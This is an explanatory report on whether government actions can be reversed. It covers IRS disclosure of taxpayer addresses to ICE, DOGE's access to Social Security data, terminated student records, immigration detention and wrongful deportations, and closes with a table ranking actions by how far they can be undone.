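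Retraining a simple risk score may take an afternoon, but retraining a large language model can take months and cost many millions of dollars. A developer can reduce the work by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their answers. It then has to retrain only the model that used the disputed record, but it must have split the data this way before training. Other methods adjust a finished model to suppress what it learned, but researchers have repeatedly recovered information that these methods were supposed to remove. Even a perfect replacement does not undo the decisions officials made with the old model.

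### How the IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses

People who live in the United States unlawfully still owe income tax, and many file returns with their home address. For years the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told the public that it did not share tax data with immigration authorities. Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress tightened after Watergate, makes tax information confidential unless an exception applies. Under one exception, the IRS may give certain information to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation. Their agency must first send a written request with the taxpayer's name and address.

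In February 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS to help locate about 700,000 people under final deportation orders. IRS policy was to refuse requests for an address alone. In April the two agencies signed an agreement on sharing addresses, the acting IRS commissioner resigned in protest, and the IRS removed the old policy from its manual.

In *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, Talwani (2026) traced the requests that followed. On 5 June, ICE asked for the addresses of 7.6 million people, whom it called "the full alien population". IRS staff rejected that request and, later in the month, another for about 7.3 million. They accepted a third, sent on 27 June, and disclosed the results on 7 August.

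Officials negotiated the agreement and approved the request, but a matching script selected the addresses. If ICE had supplied a Social Security number, the script searched the IRS's records for that name and number and returned the last known address. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the script did not compare that address with the one in ICE's request. It only checked that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a zip code. A request that gave the address as "Don't Care 12345" would have passed, Courthouse News reported. The script compared addresses only when ICE had supplied no Social Security number.

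| | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses ICE requested | About 1.28 million |
| Addresses the IRS disclosed | 47,289 |
| Matched by name and taxpayer number, with no address comparison | 42,695 |
| Matched by name and address | 4,594 |
| Disclosed on requests whose address the IRS later called incomplete or insufficient | Under 5%, or fewer than 2,365 |

Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, ruled in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times" (Bramwell, 2026, *Judge Says IRS ‘Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times’*). A clerk handling the requests one by one would probably have questioned an entry that read "Unknown Address". The script made the same omission for every person it matched by number.

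The government told Kollar-Kotelly that a single ICE employee had received all the responses. The plaintiffs, who included a taxpayers' group and two unions, argued that one person could not be personally engaged in so many criminal investigations. The government replied that an investigation could begin with a high-level view of the data. That may be true of some investigations, but Congress allowed disclosure only to the people conducting them, and an employee who merely passes a list to colleagues is not conducting an investigation.

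### Trying to get the addresses back

The Treasury did not ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, to dispose of any of the data until 23 January 2026, more than five months after the disclosure. The request, quoted in FedScoop's *IRS official says agency improperly shared some taxpayer data with ICE*, covered only the addresses disclosed on "incomplete or insufficient" information, so it left out more than 40,000 of the disclosures that Kollar-Kotelly found unlawful. According to *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (Schilling and Slowey, 2026), DHS and ICE replied that they would follow the law in dealing with the problem and would not inspect or use the tax information while court orders forbade it.

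The tax code requires an agency that receives tax records to return them or make them "undisclosable" once it has finished using them. In November 2025, Judge Kollar-Kotelly ordered the Treasury secretary to tell DHS that this requirement applied to the whole August disclosure. But an agency that says it is still investigating can keep the data, because the requirement takes effect only when the agency stops using it.

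Judge Indira Talwani went further in the separate Massachusetts case on 5 February 2026, barring DHS and ICE from inspecting, using, copying, distributing or otherwise acting on the data. Yona reports in *Federal Judge’s Injunction Halts IRS’s Taxpayer Data-Sharing With DHS and ICE* that Talwani also required ICE to give the ruling to the employee whose computer held the file.

An ICE official had told Talwani that the file was on the "lead architect's" government computer and that only this person had access to it. The official also said that ICE had identified about 33,000 updated addresses and made the data available to an enforcement team on the day they arrived. Deleting the architect's file would not remove any copy the team had made. The ban on use covers such a copy, but it came six months after the disclosure and cannot reverse anything officers did in that time, including any arrests.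 The government has appealed. In August it argued that the law authorizes the disclosures, Shaw reports in *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*.

Disclosing an address can also expose people ICE didn't ask about. Relatives often share a home, and the groups that sued before Talwani pointed out that nearly half of Korean Americans have one of three surnames, so an officer who goes to the address may find someone else who matches the name. One of the groups, which helps people in New Bedford, Massachusetts, file their taxes, said fewer people had come to it since the policy changed. Its clients had given the IRS their addresses believing the agency would keep them confidential. Deleting the disclosed records may not persuade those who stopped coming to file again.

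### A day's notice

Kollar-Kotelly had first required the IRS to give notice in September 2025, but accounts of that order differ. Law360's *Center for Taxpayer Rights et al v. Internal Revenue Service et al* (2025) reported that the IRS had to notify the court within 24 hours of receiving a request from immigration authorities. *Decision Follows Preliminary Ruling in September, Marks Major Victory for Taxpayers’ Privacy*, from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Democracy Forward, described 24 hours' notice before any disclosure. Either version would have given a judge time to act on ICE's third request, which the IRS took about six weeks to answer. If the IRS answered requests within an hour, only notice before disclosure would give a judge that time.

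On 21 November, in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the plaintiffs were likely to suffer irreparable harm. The court suspended the policy and allowed further disclosures only with advance notice and in strict compliance with the statute.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld her order on 8 September 2026, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026). It found that the IRS's procedure probably broke the law by not requiring ICE to supply an address and by not limiting disclosure to the people conducting the investigation. The judges kept the notice requirement because unlawful disclosures "would likely be difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on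 IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The government had objected that the injunction was unusual and harmful, but the judges called this "weak sauce" because the IRS could avoid alerting suspects by filing its notices under seal.

The same court had seemed more permissive in February, when it refused to block the agreement between the agencies. Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, held that the tax code allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. But that ruling covered only the written agreement, which promised that the IRS would check each request, and Edwards expressly gave no view on what the agencies did after signing it. The September case concerned the procedure they actually used, which omitted one of the promised checks.

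The two rulings are therefore compatible, and together they limit what deletion can achieve. If ICE is really investigating someone for a crime and sends a proper request, it may lawfully obtain the same address again, so deletion protects that person only until the next such request. Deletion gives more protection to people ICE has no criminal case against, or cannot identify well enough to make a proper request.

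### Social Security records on an outside server

In early 2025, about ten DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration sought access to records that include bank account numbers and medical histories. Officials granted it, and the staff could then use computers to search and copy records on almost everyone in the country. Two unions and a retirees' group sued. A federal judge in Maryland, Ellen Hollander, temporarily blocked the access on 20 March and later issued a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 6 June, which let the DOGE staff regain access while the case continued.

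On 16 January 2026, the government admitted that some of what it had told Hollander was wrong. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* describes the corrections:

- From 7 to 17 March 2025, DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. The agency could not determine what they had shared or whether it still existed.
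- On 3 March, one of them had sent DHS an encrypted file that apparently held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The agency could not open its own copy to see what was in it.
- A DOGE employee had searched the master database of Social Security numbers on the morning of 24 March, four days after Hollander's order. The agency told the court that day that it had ended all access.
- Another had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results. The agency had found no evidence that any data reached the group.

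These admissions make certified deletion almost useless for the data on the outside server, because an official cannot certify that records were destroyed when she cannot list them and her agency doesn't run the server.

In August 2025, Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, alleged that after the Supreme Court's order, DOGE staff copied a live database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud server without independent security controls. The agency replied that it knew of no breach. Borges warned that if criminals obtained the data, the government might have to give every American a new Social Security number. If each replacement took half an hour of staff time, 300 million replacements would occupy 75,000 employees for a year. Banks and employers would then have to update their own records.

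### Why the Fourth Circuit threw out the injunction

On 10 April 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, voted nine to six to throw out Hollander's injunction. Only three of the nine judges in the majority relied on the absence of irreparable harm (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026, *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*).

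Heytens and two colleagues accepted that unauthorized access is a real injury even if nobody misuses the data. They compared it to a psychiatrist giving a patient's private journal to the office janitor to read. But they thought a final judgment could probably repair the injury. The plaintiffs could claim damages under the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on federal records, and the judge could order DOGE staff to destroy any data they had obtained illegally. The plaintiffs had not explained why these remedies would be inadequate.

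The destruction order was plausible on the facts Hollander had when she ruled. The government said then that only eleven people had access, all inside the agency, so a judge could have ordered each of them to search their devices and swear to the result. After the January admissions, nobody can draw up a complete list of the people with access or of the copies.

Damages are a weaker remedy than the three judges suggest. The Privacy Act allows them only for intentional or willful violations, and in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court held that they cover only financial loss. The plaintiff, a pilot whose HIV status transportation officials learned from Social Security records, could recover nothing for his distress. A retiree who worries about her medical file has no claim for her distress either, so it is residual harm. Under the tax code, by contrast, a person can claim at least $1,000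 for each unauthorized disclosure without proving loss, unless the government made an honest mistake about the law. For 42,695 addresses, that minimum would total nearly $43 million.

The harm from disclosure was easier to predict in the D.C. Circuit's case than in the Fourth Circuit's, because the IRS had sent addresses to another agency whose job was to find the people who lived there. The Social Security plaintiffs in the Fourth Circuit had complained about access within one agency, and Hollander had not based her injunction on any later misuse.

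The courts also considered different evidence. In the IRS case, the parties agreed to add the tax agency's February admission to the appeal. In the Social Security case, Heytens called the government's corrections "alarming" but thought that an appeals court had to judge the injunction on the evidence available when Hollander issued it. Judge Robert King, writing for the six dissenters, would have used the corrected record. "The facts now known are much worse!" he wrote, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration*. Heytens's rule is defensible because appeals courts are badly placed to test new evidence, but here it helped the party that had supplied the inaccurate evidence.

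The third difference is that the Supreme Court stayed this injunction but issued no stay in the IRS case. The other six judges in the majority thought the stay settled whether the injunction could stand. Bloomberg Law's *Appellate Judges Trade Barbs Over Supreme Court Emergency Docket* (2026) describes a sharp argument over how far such orders, often issued with little explanation, should bind lower courts. Heytens added that the stay had left the injunction unable to "protect anyone from anything", whatever the Fourth Circuit decided.

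The decision is weak support for the idea that courts can repair a disclosure later, because twelve of the fifteen judges did not adopt that reasoning and the three who did confined it to a record that the government has since corrected. The case is back in Maryland, where Hollander may consider the new evidence. In June 2026, in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, Hollander (2026) refused the government's request to rescind or suspend an order she had made in April.

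### Living with a disclosure

When nobody can recall the data, the government can only try to limit the harm. Two older disclosures show what this can cost. Hackers caused the first and an official's email caused the second, so neither was an automated government action, but the people affected needed the same kind of help.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers, whom US officials linked to China, had stolen records of background checks on 21.5 million people. Applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, drug use, mental health treatment, relatives and foreign friends. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. The government paid for credit monitoring and identity theft insurance, which Congress later extended to at least ten years. In 2022 it agreed to a $63 million settlement for people who had lost money.

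These remedies were designed to deal with fraud, but the more serious danger was espionage. A foreign intelligence service could use the files to find officials with debts or with relatives it could threaten, and the fingerprints to recognize an undercover officer traveling under another name. Credit monitoring does not detect either use. The CIA reportedly withdrew some officers from Beijing as a precaution, which protected them but ended their work there.

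The British case began in February 2022, when a defence official emailed a spreadsheet that he thought contained about 150 entries. It held details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The Ministry of Defence discovered the leak only in August 2023, after someone posted extracts on Facebook. Facebook removed the posts, but the ministry could not rely on the Taliban to certify that it had no copy.

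The British government obtained a court order that barred anyone from reporting the leak or the order itself. It then set up a secret program to bring the people at greatest risk to Britain. When a judge lifted the order in July 2025, the government expected the program to cost about £850 million for some 7,000 people, or more than £100,000 each. Relocation gave those it rescued a substitute for what they had lost but did not restore it, because they had to leave their homes and often some of their relatives.

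The secrecy may have slowed the spread of the list, but it also kept most people on it from learning that they should hide or move. In 2025, Paul Rimmer, a retired intelligence official, concluded in a review for the government that the Taliban already had other ways to identify former opponents and that being on the list was unlikely to be the sole reason for an attack. He thought the government's response might even have made the list seem more valuable. In a later survey of Afghans affected by the leak, dozens said that relatives or colleagues had been killed because of it. It is very hard to establish whether the list led to any particular death.

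## Releasing detained people and returning deported people

Immigration officials can change a foreigner's status in a database, detain her, or remove her from the country. They can correct a database entry in minutes and release a detainee the same day, though release often takes a court order. Bringing someone back from abroad requires travel papers, a flight and usually another government's cooperation. One action can also lead to another. For example, a student who loses her status may face arrest, and officers can use an address from her tax records to find her.

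### Thousands of student records

A foreign student needs a visa, which lets her travel to the border and ask to enter, and immigration status, which lets her stay, study and sometimes work. ICE tracks this status in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), a database it shares with universities.

In March 2025, DHS began checking students against the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a police database that also includes missing persons and people whom prosecutors never charged. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, sets out what happened:

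1. DHS compared about 1.3 million student records with the police database and got about 16,000 matches.
2. It discarded false matches, which left about 6,400.
3. Officials sorted these by charge and outcome and sent spreadsheets to the State Department.
4. The State Department revoked about 3,000 visas and told DHS to terminate the SEVIS records of those students, and of others whose visas had already expired.

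The database comparison was automated. Officials made the decisions, but they may not have spent long on them. Andre Watson, a DHS official, testified to a "case-by-case review", but according to the magazine Reason, a federal judge found that the State Department had taken about fifteen minutes to decide to terminate all the records on the lists. If the lists held all 6,400 names, that is about seven names a second.

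ICE terminated about 5,500 records between January and early May 2025, compared with about six in all of 2024. One belonged to Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India. Police had arrested her for shoplifting in 2023, and the charge was dropped after she completed a course and community service. Her entry in the government's spreadsheet included the word "DISMISSED". ICE ended her record on 4 April anyway, without warning her, which meant she was supposed to stop working and leave the country immediately.

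Dozens of students sued, and many won temporary restraining orders. On 25 April the government gave in. It reactivated every record it had terminated in this program, including those of students who had not sued, so the correction was broader than the refunds of old tariffs. ICE also backdated Bushireddy's reactivation to 4 April, which removed the gap in her status.

Some of the damage remained. *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a March 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, notes that nobody can delete the event history in SEVIS, so her record will always show a termination and a restoration. The State Department had also revoked her visa, and it apparently did not restore the visas when ICE restored the records. Students in this position can stay and study, but if they leave the country, they need a new visa to return. Waiting times are long, and no court can review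 a consulate's refusal. A student who left in early April, as the government told her to, would already have needed a new visa to return.

The government argued that terminating a SEVIS record does not end a student's status, which would make the harm slight. The judge did not believe this, because ICE's stated reason for ending Bushireddy's record was a failure to maintain status. By early March 2026 the terminations had not resumed. But AIP reports that the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, and it is unclear whether officials still rely on simple database matches.

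### What a release gives back

A detained person can file a petition for habeas corpus, which requires the government to justify holding her. If it can't, a judge may order her release. In immigration cases, the judge often orders a bond hearing instead. At that hearing, an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, decides whether she can go free while her case continues and how much money she must deposit.

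Detained immigrants filed 100,793 habeas cases between January 2025 and 1 December 2026, including some filed twice, according to *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026). That is about 150 cases for every federal district judgeship. Filings peaked in February 2026 and have slowed since April.

Most of the surge followed a 2025 policy of holding many immigrants without bond hearings. Judges have mostly rejected the policy. Reuters' *4,400 Court Rulings Tossed ICE Imprisonments Since October* (2026) counted more than 4,400 rulings of unlawful detention in the four and a half months to mid-February. Around the same time, ProPublica cited a Politico analysis in which more than 300 judges had ruled against the policy and 14 had upheld it. But the appeals courts have split, and CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's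 mandatory detention policy* reported that the Supreme Court agreed in October to decide the question. If the Court sides with the government, many detentions that judges have ruled unlawful will turn out to have been lawful.

How long a wrongly detained person waits for a ruling depends heavily on where ICE holds them. *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* (Astudillo, 2026) analyzed more than 70,000 cases about whether immigrants were detained unlawfully. Courts in Minnesota often decided within two weeks, courts in California and Florida usually took weeks, and judges in parts of Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more. Some detainees asked to be deported rather than keep waiting, and the government deported others before a judge could rule.

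A ruling in the detainee's favor may not end the detention either. Michigan Public's *Judges ruled immigrants "unlawfully detained" in Michigan* (2026) tracks what happened after federal judges granted about 500 petitions. The judges typically gave the government a few business days to release the person or hold a bond hearing. Dozens of people went free, and about 200 more were granted bond but had to pay it before they could leave. Many others stayed in detention. One of them, Luis Fernandez-Escalante, a Venezuelan asylum seeker, got his hearing six days after he learned that a federal judge had ordered it. The immigration judge called him a flight risk, noting that his family owned no property. In mid-April, after nearly six months, he was still in detention.

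Some detainees file a second petition to challenge the bond hearing, and a few have succeeded. This requires more legal work and adds weeks to their confinement. Limited reversal capacity makes importers wait for refunds, on which they can at least earn interest, but in Mississippi and Michigan it has kept people imprisoned longer.

Habeas corpus ends a person's detention only from the day of release. InvestigateWest's *Most WA federal rulings found immigrant detentions flouted due process* describes a mechanic in Washington State who arrived late for an appointment in his family's asylum case after being up the night before with a sick child. Officers detained him for 22 days. His release let him return to work, but it could not restore the lost time with his family or his missed wages.

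If someone has already spent 22 days in jail, a criminal court can make up for that time by taking 22 days off the sentence. An immigration detainee has no sentence to shorten, so the remaining possible remedy is money. A federal statute lets people whom a federal court wrongly convicted and imprisoned claim up to $50,000 for each year, but it doesn't cover immigration detention. At that maximum rate, about $137 a day, the mechanic's 22 days would be worth about $3,000. To get any money, he would have to sue for false imprisonment and prove that the officers acted wrongfully, which can take years and may cost more than he would win.

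None of these accounts of detention describes software choosing whom to hold.

### An arrest that began with a face match

Robert Williams became a suspect because of facial recognition software. In 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The state police ran a still from the security video through the software, which compares a face with a large collection of photographs and returns the most similar ones. One result was an old driving licence photo of Williams.

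The match was only a lead, but police did little to check it. They showed Williams's photo in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video, and she picked him. Nobody asked Williams where he had been on the day of the theft. In January 2020, Detroit officers handcuffed him on his front lawn in front of his wife and two small daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

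Prosecutors dropped the case, and in 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit. That is $10,000 for each hour he was held, over 1,700 times the rate in the federal wrongful conviction statute, which suggests little agreement about what a lost hour is worth. The police also agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a line-up that came directly from one. These rules may protect people the software picks in the future, but they can do little for a child who remembers officers taking her father away.

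### When a detainee dies

No later court ruling can undo a detainee's death. At least 30 people died in ICE custody in 2025, the most in any year since 2004. Some would have died of the same illness at home, so the number does not measure how many deaths detention caused.

Hiu Lui Ng, a computer engineer from New York who had overstayed a visa, complained of severe back pain for months in 2008 while he was detained. Jail staff accused him of faking it. His lawyers filed a habeas petition to get him proper medical care, and on 1 August doctors found that he had advanced cancer and a broken spine. He died five days later, aged 34. His widow sued over his treatment, but a lawsuit can compensate only the survivors. No automated step is known to have been involved in Ng's case. But if software wrongly selects someone for detention, a mistake that looks correctable at arrest may become permanent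 because of something unrelated to the software, such as poor medical care in jail.

### *Nken v. Holder* and the promise of return

The leading case on whether deportation can be undone is *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, from Cameroon, asked a court to pause his removal while it considered his appeal. The government argued that he first had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the law forbade his removal. The Supreme Court rejected that stricter test and applied the ordinary one for pausing an order, which includes irreparable harm as a factor.

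That part of the decision helped Nken, but the Court also held that removal is "not categorically irreparable". It reasoned that since 1996 a removed person has been able to continue her appeal from abroad, and that if she wins, the government can bring her back and restore her previous status. Someone who wants a pause must therefore point to a particular harm beyond removal itself, such as the danger of persecution.

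The second reason depended on what the government did for people who won, and the Court had relied on the government's brief for this. *So Rakoff Was On To Something* (Blackman, 2012) quotes the brief's claim that "by policy and practice" the government helped such people return. Immigrants' groups had not seen this happen and sued for the records behind the claim. A judge ordered the government to release parts of the emails in which its lawyers had prepared the brief.

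On 24 April 2012, three years after the decision, the Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government in the Supreme Court, wrote to the Court to correct the statement. The brief had wrongly implied that the government had systematic procedures for returning deported people, according to ABA Journal's *DOJ Tells of Error on Immigration Policy*. The Office ended the letter by regretting "the necessity for this letter" (Denniston, 2012, *Regrets, but no apology*).

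By then the government had created the policy it had earlier claimed to have. ICE's *Facilitating the Return to the United States of Certain Lawfully Removed Aliens* defines "facilitate" as allowing the person to travel, for example by issuing a letter that lets them board a flight, and letting them in on arrival if necessary. ICE does not have to book or pay for the flight. The policy covers people whom the government removed lawfully while their appeals were pending, but not people it had no right to remove.

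The National Immigrant Justice Center's *Nken v. Holder* records that advocates asked the Court to remove the references to the supposed policy from its opinion. The opinion still contains the passage on return. In one sense the holding doesn't need that passage, because removal is "not categorically irreparable" as long as the harm from some removals can be repaired, and some of it can. A single man who flies home to a safe country, finds work and comes back a year later after winning his appeal may have lost relatively little. But the Court's reasoning also makes return sound routine, although the government had no established procedure for it in 2009.

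### Kilmar Abrego Garcia

In 2019 an immigration judge barred the government from sending Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran living in Maryland, to El Salvador, where he feared persecution. On 15 March 2025 the government flew him there, and El Salvador put him in a prison for alleged terrorists. An ICE official admitted in a sworn statement that the deportation was an "administrative error", ABC News' *Timeline* reports. The government alleged that he belonged to the gang MS-13, which he denies.

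The same official said the error happened when Abrego Garcia, a reserve on the passenger list, moved up as other people came off it. The list did not show that he was protected from removal to El Salvador. The official did not describe software choosing the passengers, so the case is evidence of a missing entry, not of an automated decision.

On 4 April, Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to "facilitate and effectuate" his return within three days. On 10 April, the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to "facilitate" his return but told her to clarify what she meant by "effectuate", and warned her to respect the president's authority over foreign affairs. A court can give orders to officials who are parties to a case and punish them if they disobey, but it has no such power over a foreign government holding a prisoner in its own territory. A judge can therefore require American officials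 to request a prisoner's return, issue papers and send a plane, but can't guarantee that the foreign government will release the prisoner.

The administration read "facilitate" narrowly, much as ICE's policy does, and said it only had to let Abrego Garcia in if he reached the border. An appeals court rejected that reading. At a White House meeting with President Trump, El Salvador's president said he would not send Abrego Garcia back. Yet in early June, when the United States wanted him for a criminal trial, El Salvador handed him over. The United States already had some influence, because it was paying El Salvador to hold people it had deported. These facts make it hard to accept the claim that officials were powerless, though they don't prove that a sincere request in April would have worked.

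The Supreme Court had also said that the government should handle his case as if it had never sent him to El Salvador. But he returned to face charges of transporting migrants illegally, spent the summer in jail in Tennessee, and was free for only a few days before ICE detained him again and held him until December. A judge dismissed the charges in May 2026, and in August the government asked an appeals court to revive them, according to ABC News' *DOJ asks appeals court to reinstate human smuggling case* (2026).

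Meanwhile the government tried to deport him to a series of African countries. He had offered to go to Costa Rica, but the government argued that this would be "prejudicial" to the United States because of its negotiations with Liberia (Law360's *Ábrego García Can't Force Costa Rica Removal, DOJ Says*). He arrived in Spain on 25 November 2026. He hopes to return to his family's home in Maryland after Trump leaves office (PBS News' *Ábrego García, a Salvadoran mistakenly deported by U.S., goes to Spain*, 2026).

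He is the best-known person to come back to the United States after a wrongful deportation, but he now lives abroad again. His return did not restore the life he had before his arrest, and officials who had lost in court kept looking for other lawful ways to remove him.

### Two orders in the autumn of 2026

The two newest orders concern Lopez and I.D. Both were protected from removal to their own countries, so the government sent them to countries where they had never lived.

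Kenis Lopez Gonzalez, from Nicaragua, ran a construction company in Minnesota and had no criminal record. In 2024, a judge ruled that he could not be deported to Nicaragua because he might be tortured there. ICE detained him in January 2026 and deported him to the Central African Republic in August. On 30 October, Judge Jeffrey Bryan found that officials had probably violated his right to due process. He ordered them to arrange Lopez's return by "taking all reasonable steps within their control" (Cameron, 2026, *ICE ordered to return man deported to African nation*). At the time, Lopez was afraid to go outside because criminals had targeted him, and he did not have the papers he needed to leave the country on his own.

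The second order concerns a mother of three, known in court as I.D., who came to Colorado's attention through a habeas petition that arrived a day late to keep her there. She had moved from Guinea to the United States at 14, and an immigration judge later found that she would probably face persecution if she went back. Rahman (2026), in *Judge orders ICE to return deported woman, calls conduct 'disgraceful'*, gives the sequence:

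| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September | About 20 ICE agents surround her car and arrest her without showing a warrant |
| 24 September | Her lawyer files a habeas petition |
| 25 September | Judge William Martínez forbids ICE to move her out of Colorado, but it already has |
| 12 October | ICE deports her to Ghana |
| 14 October | Government lawyers tell the court |
| 3 December | The judge orders her return |

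Her lawyer acted within a day and the judge within two days, but she still ended up in Ghana. ICE had moved her through California, Texas and Louisiana while her family and lawyers tried to find her, and the judge concluded that it had done so to deceive them. Even a court that acts quickly will struggle to protect someone it can't locate. Some courts now automatically pause removals when they receive a petition, which helps only if the agency complies.

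Guards held her in a hotel in Ghana. *US judge orders return of woman deported to Ghana* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to her lawyers, the authorities there tried to send her on to Cameroon, Kenya and Guinea itself. In Guinea, she would have faced the persecution from which the immigration judge had protected her. This is the kind of specific harm required under *Nken*, and here it depends on what a third country might do next, which neither an American judge nor ICE controls.

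Martínez ordered the government to take all available steps to bring her back immediately, to release her on the same terms as before, and not to detain her again without first proving that she is dangerous or likely to flee. Her deportation order still stands. Officials must tell him on 8 December how and when they will return her.

Accounts of both cases describe decisions by officers and mention no automated step.

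### Who has come back

Return orders have had mixed results. The quickest correction was for a gay Guatemalan man known as O.C.G., whom the government deported to Mexico in February 2025, two days after a judge protected him from removal to Guatemala. Mexico then sent him to Guatemala, where he went into hiding. A judge in Boston ordered his return on 23 May, and he was back on 4 June.

The government first told the court that O.C.G. had said he was not afraid to go to Mexico. It relied on an entry in the program ICE uses to track deportations, and later admitted that it could find no officer who had asked him. The entry was false, but nobody has shown that the program made any decision in his case.

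| Person | Sent to | Return ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O.C.G. | Mexico, then Guatemala | May 2025 | Returned in June 2025 |
| Kilmar Abrego Garcia | El Salvador | April 2025 | Returned in June 2025, left for Spain in November 2026 |
| "Cristian", a Venezuelan asylum seeker | El Salvador | April 2025 | Sent to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange in July 2025 |
| Jose Eliezer Martinez-Andino | Honduras | June 2026 | In Honduras when the judge ruled |
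| Kenis Lopez Gonzalez | Central African Republic | October 2026 | In the Central African Republic when the judge ruled |
| I.D. | Ghana | December 2026 | In Ghana when the judge ruled, with a hearing due on 8 December |

These few publicized cases can't establish a success rate. They show that a return can take less than two weeks when the government cooperates, and that another government's plans can take effect before a court order is carried out. "Cristian" had fled Venezuela and sought asylum, but the exchange that freed him from the Salvadoran prison sent him back to Venezuela.

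The two sides may disagree about whether a deportation took place. Judge Beryl Howell found that officials had moved Martinez-Andino, a 20-year-old Honduran man, between at least six detention centers and kept him from his lawyers for more than ten days. DHS said he had left voluntarily and denied that he had been kept from his lawyers, according to ABC News' *Judge orders return of deported Honduran man whose removal 'boggles the mind'* (2026). Howell's order for his return also covers his daughter, a US citizen.

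### The case for prompt removal

The government has serious reasons for wanting to remove people quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court recognized in *Nken* that the public always has an interest in carrying out removal orders promptly, and that this interest grows when someone is dangerous or has abused the legal process to gain time. Most people with a final order have already had a chance to put their case to an immigration judge. If every appeal paused removal, some people would appeal only for the delay. Some would disappear, and others would spend the extra months in the sort of detention that makes people ask to be deported. Quick removal may be kinder to a detainee who has no realistic chance of winning.

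Officials also defend sending people to third countries. A ruling that someone can't be sent to Nicaragua does not give him a right to live in Minnesota. If the United States could not send him elsewhere, he could stay indefinitely despite an order to leave. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, says the agreements with other countries let the government remove people "so barbaric that even their home countries won't take them back".

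That description doesn't fit Lopez or I.D., neither of whom had a criminal record. The argument from earlier hearings is also weaker for them. Each had already appeared before an immigration judge, but the judge had considered whether Nicaragua or Guinea was safe, and nobody had given them a proper chance to explain why the Central African Republic or Ghana might not be. The Supreme Court is due to hear a challenge to third-country removals on 9 December.

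## Ranking the actions by how far they can be undone

A ranking of particular actions by how far they can be undone should take account of whom the mistake affected and how long it lasted, because the type of harm alone can mislead. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks harms by type. It puts physical or medical harm third for irreversibility and economic harm tenth, because compensation, restructuring or a legal remedy can often repair economic damage. Some cases roughly fit this order. The United States refunded more than $100 billion in tariffs within months, but a judge may be unable to get one woman back from Ghana. Other cases don't fit, since a bruise heals in a week, while an eviction that follows a stopped benefit can trouble a family for years.

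| Action | Can it be annulled? | Can it be restored? | Reversal cost | Residual harm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled bank transfer sent twice, noticed within five banking days | Yes | Yes, if the money is still in the account | Low | Slight | Readily reversible |
| Benefit stopped for a week, family has savings | Yes | Yes | Low | Slight | Readily reversible |
| File opened by an unauthorized colleague, with a complete access log | Yes | Nearly, though the colleague may remember it | Low | Slight | Readily reversible |
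| Instant payment to the wrong person, who is easy to find | Yes, but the transfer stands | Yes, if she repays | High | Slight | Reversible only by costly process |
| One dismissal, post still open | Yes | Mostly | High | Often slight | Reversible only by costly process |
| Two-month deportation of a single man to a safe home country | Yes | Mostly | High | Fairly slight | Reversible only by costly process |
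| Benefit stopped for six months, family evicted | Yes | The money, but not the home | High | Serious | Never reversible |
| Overseas office closed for a year | Yes | Rarely | Very high | Serious | Never reversible |
| Medical file published online | Yes | No | High, with no clear end | Serious | Never reversible |
| Night in custody | Yes | No | Low for release, high for compensation | Serious for most people | Never reversible |
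| Deportation into a foreign prison | Yes | Only from the day of return | Very high, and another government must agree | Serious | Never reversible |
| Death in custody | Only the detention order | No | No sum is enough | Total | Never reversible |

These are judgments about typical cases, and the order within a rank means nothing.

A court can annul almost every action in the table, so annulment hardly distinguishes them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that annulment may be impractical or harmful when an AI system has decided a large number of claims. Cancelling every decision could take benefits away from people whom the system had correctly approved. A court can instead send the decisions back to the agency for correction and leave them in force meanwhile. But annulment may be necessary if the AI has systematically refused eligible people.

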